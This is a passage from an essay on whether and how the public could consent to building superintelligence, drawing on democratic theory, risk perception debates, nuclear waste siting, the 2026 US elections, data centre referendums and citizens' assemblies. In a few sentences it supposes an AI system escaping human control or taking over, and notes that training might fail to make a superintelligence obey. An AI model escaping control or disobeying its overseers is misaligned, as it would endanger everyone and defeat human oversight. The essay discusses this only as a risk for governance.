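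He wants democracy in AI to come from making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, rather than from having more people take part in more decisions.

His first objection works for most AI products but is hard to apply to superintelligence. A bakery needs no vote because people who dislike its bread can go elsewhere, whereas nobody can avoid a catastrophic risk to the whole world. His second objection assumes that existing institutions are dealing with the matter. If they were, there would be less reason to create new ones. His other objections are warnings about how to involve the public, and they remain important however great the danger.

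Himmelreich's position fits fairly well with the demand that elected governments, rather than companies, authorise superintelligence, but it conflicts with the idea that everyone affected must personally take part in the decision.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, give a reason for consulting the public even when this won't improve the decision. They distinguish justifications that depend on good results from ones that depend on how people treat each other. If only results mattered, a company with better judgment than the public could ignore the public. On their view, developers must listen to the people their systems affect in order to treat them as equals and not dominate them. Even a kind master who always chooses well for his servants has a power over them that he shouldn't have.

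Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment on an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, although 80% of the groups left it as it was. They acknowledge that people in those groups may have valued being heard or may simply have found that no better division was available. Dividing goods is also very different from risking extinction, but the result suggests that people can care about having a say even if they don't use it to change anything.

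In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common sceptical arguments about democratising AI as misconceptions, but they also report that people still disagree about what the term means. A company may mean giving everyone cheap access to a chatbot, which gives the public no influence over what the company builds next.

### Should dread guide policy?

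Even people who accept that the public should have a say may doubt that its fears are a good guide. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005) that mental shortcuts and social pressure lead people to exaggerate many risks. He wanted governments to give more authority to experts who are insulated from politics and compare the costs and benefits of each rule. Such experts might point out, for example, that closing a safe bridge because voters are frightened of it could push drivers onto a more dangerous road, where more of them would die.

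Paul Slovic and the law professor Dan Kahan disagreed in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review they wrote with Donald Braman and John Gastil. They argue that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their cultural outlook, a tendency they call cultural cognition. Someone who values self-reliance may see little danger in guns, while someone who values solidarity may see a great deal. On this view, public fears partly express ideas about what a good society looks like, so experts who dismiss these fears as mistakes are also overruling people's values, often without noticing.

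Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is itself a result of people's limited ability to reason about risk. If a man believes guns are safe mainly because his friends do, that's a reason to check the belief rather than defer to it. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that "a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such perceptions".

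Some public opposition to transformative AI rests on factual error and some on values. It may be possible to tell them apart by seeing whether an objection survives better information. Suppose a woman opposes superintelligence because she thinks it has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a trustworthy expert convinces her that the chance is 1%. If she then drops her objection, correcting her mistake was enough. If she still objects because a company in California made the choice without her, or because its owners would get most of the benefits, her objection is about control and fairness, which a better risk estimate can't resolve.

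Slovic's own ratings only partly support the idea that dread is a protest about control, since being involuntary didn't make a risk seem larger to people. A poll about fear could therefore miss her objection.

Sunstein's remedy also works less well for AI than for most hazards. Experts can compare the costs and benefits of a bridge because they have records of accidents, but for superintelligence they have only judgments, which range from almost no risk to near-certain doom. Many of the people who know the most also work for AI companies. Misfearing, as Sunstein uses the term, includes neglecting serious dangers as well as exaggerating small ones. Coleman and colleagues found that the median American thought the chance of human extinction would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's top priority, which looks like too little fear by Sunstein's standard.

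Kahan himself offered the best defence of leaving such matters to experts. His blog post *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005) suggested that cost-benefit analysis can help people avoid a fight about values. When politicians argue openly about whose way of life the law should endorse, the losers feel that the state has insulted them. A dry discussion of costs lets both sides accept the result. This defence may become more relevant to AI, because the fear that AI will end humanity has become partisan. If that fear becomes part of people's political identity, a vote on AI may mainly reveal which party they support.

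A sensible division of labour would have experts estimate the danger and the public decide how much of it is acceptable. The division can't be perfect, since experts have values and citizens have relevant knowledge, but it stops either group from claiming too much. A majority can't make superintelligence safe by voting for it, and a safety researcher who puts the risk at 2% has no special authority to say that 2% is acceptable.

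### Which public?

So far "the public" has mostly meant Americans, because American companies build many of the most powerful models and American pollsters ask the most questions about them. Americans are only about 4% of the world's people. At a summit in Delhi, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that a few countries could not decide the future of AI and that it should not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires". *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, a column in South Africa's Daily Maverick, quotes him and calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity.

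Political theorists call the question of who should get a vote the "boundary problem". The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have an equal say in it. The principle is attractive but hard to apply to ordinary politics. An American decision on interest rates affects borrowers in Brazil, yet few people think Brazilians should vote in American elections. A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people whom the decision-makers can force to obey. That explains why citizens vote on their own country's laws and foreigners don't.

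Superintelligence makes the all-affected principle much more persuasive, because it could kill people in Brazil just as it could kill people in the United States. The rival principle may even lead to the same conclusion, since a company that puts a person's life at risk and gives her no way to avoid it subjects her to its decision more completely than most laws do.

If the relevant public is the whole world, American opinion alone can't show whether it has agreed. In the Ipsos survey, 79% of Indians were excited about AI products, compared with 33% of Americans. India has roughly one billion adults, so even if the true share were half that, it would have more excited adults than the United States has adults. In Brauner's small comparison, Chinese participants were also more optimistic than Germans. A worldwide vote on AI products might well pass, but nobody knows how one on superintelligence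 would go, because liking a phone app is little evidence of wanting superintelligence.

Refusing to build transformative AI also affects people who had no say in the decision. If Americans stopped AI development, a sick woman in Lagos might miss a cure. She would have a reasonable complaint, but people who think harming others is worse than failing to help them would consider it weaker than if an American company had endangered her life. Consequentialists would treat the two complaints as equal if the losses were equal.

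A country's public has more authority to restrain its own companies than to approve a risk for the world. American voters can tell a company in San Francisco to stop, just as they can forbid it to dump waste in the Pacific, but they can't accept a risk on behalf of Nigerians.

### What a majority could permit

If most citizens fear advanced AI, their government may legitimately slow or restrict its development, even if the danger turns out to be smaller than they think. Governments regulate medicines, aircraft and food on the basis of uncertain risks, and voters who regret a restriction can lift it. Majority fear doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, and it doesn't justify banning harmless products such as a translation app. But when most people are afraid, a company can't claim to be carrying out the public's wishes by building superintelligence quickly. In the United States, where 5%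 wanted this, the government already has enough support to slow the companies down.

If most citizens welcome advanced AI, their government can legitimately fund it, allow it and accept the ordinary risks of new technology. People who opposed it would have to live with job losses or more automated government services, as they do with other policies they dislike, though they could demand compensation. Majority support is a much weaker justification for risking extinction, because the outvoted minority could not reverse the decision at the next election and people in other countries would have had no vote.

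Nuclear deterrence is a strong precedent for the view that elections are enough. For decades, elected governments have kept weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people, including in countries that have no such weapons and never agreed to the danger. Many citizens think those governments have acted legitimately. But governments have always defended deterrence as a way to prevent a worse catastrophe, and they may not be able to say the same of superintelligence. They could if they approved it to prevent a greater danger, but not if they approved it for faster economic growth.

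## How could public agreement be sought?

Communities have accepted genetic research and nuclear waste when they had the power to refuse them. When Congress imposed a waste site on Nevada, the state fought it for decades and no waste arrived. But no community could opt out of a global AI catastrophe. For AI, the closest thing to public agreement is probably a decision by elected legislatures, with citizens' assemblies advising them.

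### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned to refit a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and the city council held public hearings. Protesters' signs read "No Recombination Without Representation," and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory, according to Cambridge Day (2026), a local news site. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time that the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. The pause lasted six months.

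The council also wanted a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in the City of Cambridge's letter of August 1976. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the rest. He also rejected a panel of biologists because the dispute had begun among scientists and most of them already had a view. He chose residents instead, including a nun from a local hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

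Sullivan asked them only whether the research might harm public health in the city. They could hire consultants and request reports from the universities' safety committees. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury does. In December they agreed that the research should go ahead, with conditions added to the federal guidelines. Cambridge City Council (1977) adopted the conditions by ordinance, including a requirement that each institution write a manual of its procedures. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, the vote was unanimous, and even Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, supported the ordinance.

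The board advised the council, which gave authorisation. Boston, just across the river, had no vote, although an escaped germ could have spread there. The process still turned a 5–4 split into unanimity in about seven months, and Cambridge now has 130 biotech companies with permits for biological research. However, Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies, remembers that residents took the scientists' voluntary pause as an admission of guilt. An AI company that paused voluntarily might frighten people in the same way.

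### Nuclear waste and a finished reactor

Radioactive waste is a harder test because people dread it so much. Governments have tried both imposing waste sites on communities and asking communities to volunteer, and Austria once put nuclear power to a national vote.

| Place | What the authorities asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Nothing: in 1987 Congress made it the only candidate site | Nevada's governor objected in 2002, and Congress overrode him | The Obama administration abandoned the project |
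| Eurajoki, Finland | Whether to host the national repository | The municipal council, which had a legal veto | It agreed in 2000, by 20 votes to 7, and parliament approved in 2001 |
| Sweden | Whether to allow studies, then whether to host the repository | Storuman and Malå in local referendums, and later Östhammar's council | Storuman and Malå refused in the 1990s, Östhammar agreed in 2020 and the government approved in 2022 |
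| Canada | Which communities would consider hosting a repository | The town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, after 22 communities had shown interest | Both agreed in 2024 to go on to detailed study of a site |
| Austria | Whether to switch on the finished Zwentendorf reactor | All voters, in 1978 | 50.5% said no, and the reactor never ran |

The power to refuse seems to have mattered more than money. Congress offered Nevada up to $20 million a year if it gave up its right to object, and Nevada declined. In Sweden, the waste company left Storuman and Malå after they voted no, which gave other towns reason to believe that a no would count. Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which were competing for the repository, also agreed that the town that lost would get three-quarters of about 2 billion kronor of investment from the industry, so the money was not a reward for saying yes.

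Payment can even reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site, and 51% said yes. When they added that the government would pay every resident, support fell to 25%. Apparently, some people who would have accepted the site as a civic duty refused it once they were offered money.

Independent information also helped. Swedish towns could hire their own experts with money from a fund financed by the nuclear industry, so they didn't have to rely on the company's claims. Decisions also came in stages. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed only to further study, so it could still refuse the burial of waste.

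Another possible explanation for these successes is that some places are readier to agree, whatever procedure a government follows. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, so many residents knew people who worked in the industry. But Ignace also agreed, and it had no power station.

The Austrian vote shows that the public can refuse a technology after a company has paid for it. Parliament banned nuclear power a few weeks later. The vote also shows how crude a referendum can be. Turnout was 64%, and the no side won by fewer than 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people were probably voting on him rather than on nuclear power. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, so Americans couldn't settle the question of superintelligence this way without changing their constitution.

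### Which of these conditions AI can meet

A right to refuse is the hardest condition of consent for AI to meet, because no country can avoid exposure to what others build. Refusal would work only if every country able to build transformative AI agreed to respect it, and even then each person could at most vote on the decision.

Governments would have to pay any compensation in advance, for instance with a share of AI companies' profits. This would make the bet fairer, but the Swiss result suggests that it might not make it more popular.

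Independent information is the easiest condition to meet. A government could pay for experts who answer to the public and require companies to show them unpublished test results. Those experts would still disagree about the odds, as scientists did in Cambridge, but residents there reached a decision anyway.

A decision about AI can be reversible only up to a point. A legislature could approve one generation of models at a time and stop after any of them, as Canada's communities could stop after any study. But once a system had escaped human control, or a company had published a dangerous model for anyone to copy, a vote to withdraw permission could not undo it.

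### Elections and laws

Elections are the usual way to authorise decisions that bind everyone. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which are serious matters but distinct from the risk of catastrophe.

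AI also decided few votes. In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, it came last among the issues that drove people's choices, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, the same respondents put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry less about any one thing AI had done than about a world that felt "less and less in their control".

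This election fell short of Olle Häggström's standard for collective consent, because the risk of catastrophe was not at the centre of the campaign. The winners' general authority to pass laws covers AI, but they can't claim that voters told them what to do about superintelligence.

Company money made the result harder to interpret. Political groups focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and took money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent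 about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest general election races lost, so party seems to have mattered more than AI.

Congress may act anyway. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) expects it to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. He was guessing the morning after the election, and President Trump would have to sign the bill. Such a law would let a public body say no to a company, which would be real authorisation if Congress had first openly debated the risk of catastrophe.

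The main objection to relying on Congress is that it would authorise a danger to people who can't vote in its elections. Time is also short if Paul Christiano is right about the danger in the coming year, since the new Congress doesn't meet until January. Low turnout is a lesser problem, though only about half of eligible Americans voted in 2018, the highest midterm turnout in a century.

### Votes on data centres

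Some Americans have voted directly on the data centres used for AI. In April 2026 Port Washington, a small city near Milwaukee, became the first to pass a referendum restricting them, by roughly two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). On 3 November the restrictive side won 40 of 41 local contests, which included five full bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). By 13 November the restrictive side had won 46 of the year's 47 contests (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

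These figures exaggerate how united the country is, because opponents mostly chose where votes were held. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) notes that 31 of the 38 measures on a list in September came from citizens' petitions, and few people collect signatures against something their neighbours want. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) gives a better picture of national opinion. In February and March, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Opposition had reached 61% by the summer.

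Polls differ on how much data centres mattered in November's elections. In an NBC poll just before the vote, 3% of voters called them the country's most important issue. In the exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), they were a major factor for over half of voters. Both results can be true, since voters can care a good deal about an issue without ranking it first. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), from Reason, a magazine that favours data centres, says that voters worry mainly about electricity prices.

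A local vote is the nearest thing in AI policy to the Swedish and Finnish approach, because residents can refuse and make the company go elsewhere. But the vote only decides what happens on that land. A town that accepts a data centre in return for tax payments has agreed to the noise and the power lines, but not, for itself or anyone else, to whatever a company trains there. Refusing doesn't protect the town from the effects of that training either, since the company can train the same model in another state.

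Many refusals together could still slow AI down. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Most Americans say they want slower growth, but these refusals would be an odd way to get it, since voters were mostly deciding about their electricity bills.

Some of these decisions are also hard to undo. The magazine Governing quotes a campaigner in Monterey Park, California, who was pleased that future city councils couldn't overturn the town's ban. The developer had already withdrawn and nobody formally opposed the measure, so voters probably heard one side much more than the other.

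### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Unlike ordinary polls, deliberative polls try to find out what people would think after learning more about an issue. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and organisers have used it more than 150 times in 50 countries, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* Participants rate a set of proposals from 0 to 10 and read balanced briefing papers. They then discuss the proposals in small groups, question a panel of experts and rate the proposals again. A citizens' assembly is similar, but its members usually write joint recommendations.

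In October 2025 Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on AI with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared the results with control groups. Even a perfectly random sample of 202 has a margin of error of about 7 points. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the poll was about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, not about generative AI. It therefore gives legislators useful advice about one kind of software but almost none about superintelligence.

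Deliberation has tended to make people friendlier to AI. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, cites earlier research that found this and analyses a poll that Stanford ran with Meta in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In an experiment summarised on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, people who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of it. The experiment had a control group, so the learning probably caused the change.

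At the Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by contrast, the audience's average estimate of the danger rose. The two results don't conflict, because the deliberations were about useful applications and the talk was about extinction. Nobody knows how the views of a random sample of the public would change after a fair hearing on superintelligence, but a government could find out for far less than the cost of one data centre.

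Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal object that companies that consult the public choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Their objection applies here too. Meta helped run the four-country poll, and Microsoft and DoorDash joined a forum on AI agents that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab convened. Stanford's involvement makes crude manipulation unlikely. But a company has little reason to pay for a forum on whether it should exist, so these events tend to be about how people would like AI products to behave.

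Taiwan has shown that a government can do more with such advice. In 2024 its digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random people and convened about 450 of them online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of them made with AI. Parliament passed a law against such advertisements within months. As in Cambridge, the assembly advised and parliament authorised, and the process might be just fast enough for AI.

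Assemblies could also include people whom national elections leave out. Meta's forum on bullying in virtual worlds drew more than 6,300 people from 32 countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, so a worldwide deliberation is practical. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) wants the pace of development set by an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* campaigns for a more modest version, in which assemblies feed into international talks.

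Landemore's proposal comes closest to satisfying the all-affected principle, but it has two weaknesses. A company in California would have no legal duty to obey the assembly unless governments agreed to enforce its decisions. And the other 8 billion people would not have chosen its members or heard the discussions. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that asking citizens to defer blindly to such a body is undemocratic, because it has changed only its own members' minds. An assembly of a thousand people could give excellent advice, but it couldn't consent on behalf of people who had never heard of it.

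In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) proposes giving public deliberation legal force. Anthropic trains its models to follow written principles it calls a constitution. Abiri thinks that when a company writes such a document alone, it asks the public to trust it with political choices. He wants citizens to draft one through hearings and assemblies, and wants the law to require, or strongly encourage, companies to train every leading model in the country on it. He acknowledges assuming that this kind of training works as its developers claim. That is reasonable for a chatbot's manners, but people fear that training could fail to make a superintelligence obey. His plan also leaves open whether anyone should build AI, since it governs only how AI behaves.

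### Limits on risk set by public bodies

A legislature could instead set the highest chance of catastrophe it would tolerate and require developers to show that their risk was below it. Regulators already do this for factories and reactors. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that a plant's neighbours already faced. That limit came to about 1 in 2 million a year. Christiano's estimate of about 10% for an AI takeover in the coming year is about 200,000 times that limit, although a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

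Elected politicians would choose the number, perhaps on an assembly's advice. If Congress passed such a limit after an open debate, the authorisation would be unusually clear, because voters would know how much danger their representatives had accepted and could punish them for it.

A limit on risk would be hard to apply because nobody can measure the risk. A developer could put a model's risk at one in a million while a critic put it at one in ten. The limit would be useful only if the law said who had to prove whether a developer met it. If developers had to prove that they did, they would have to stop until the science improved, which is roughly what the Statement on Superintelligence demands. If the regulator had to prove that they didn't, the limit would stop almost nobody.
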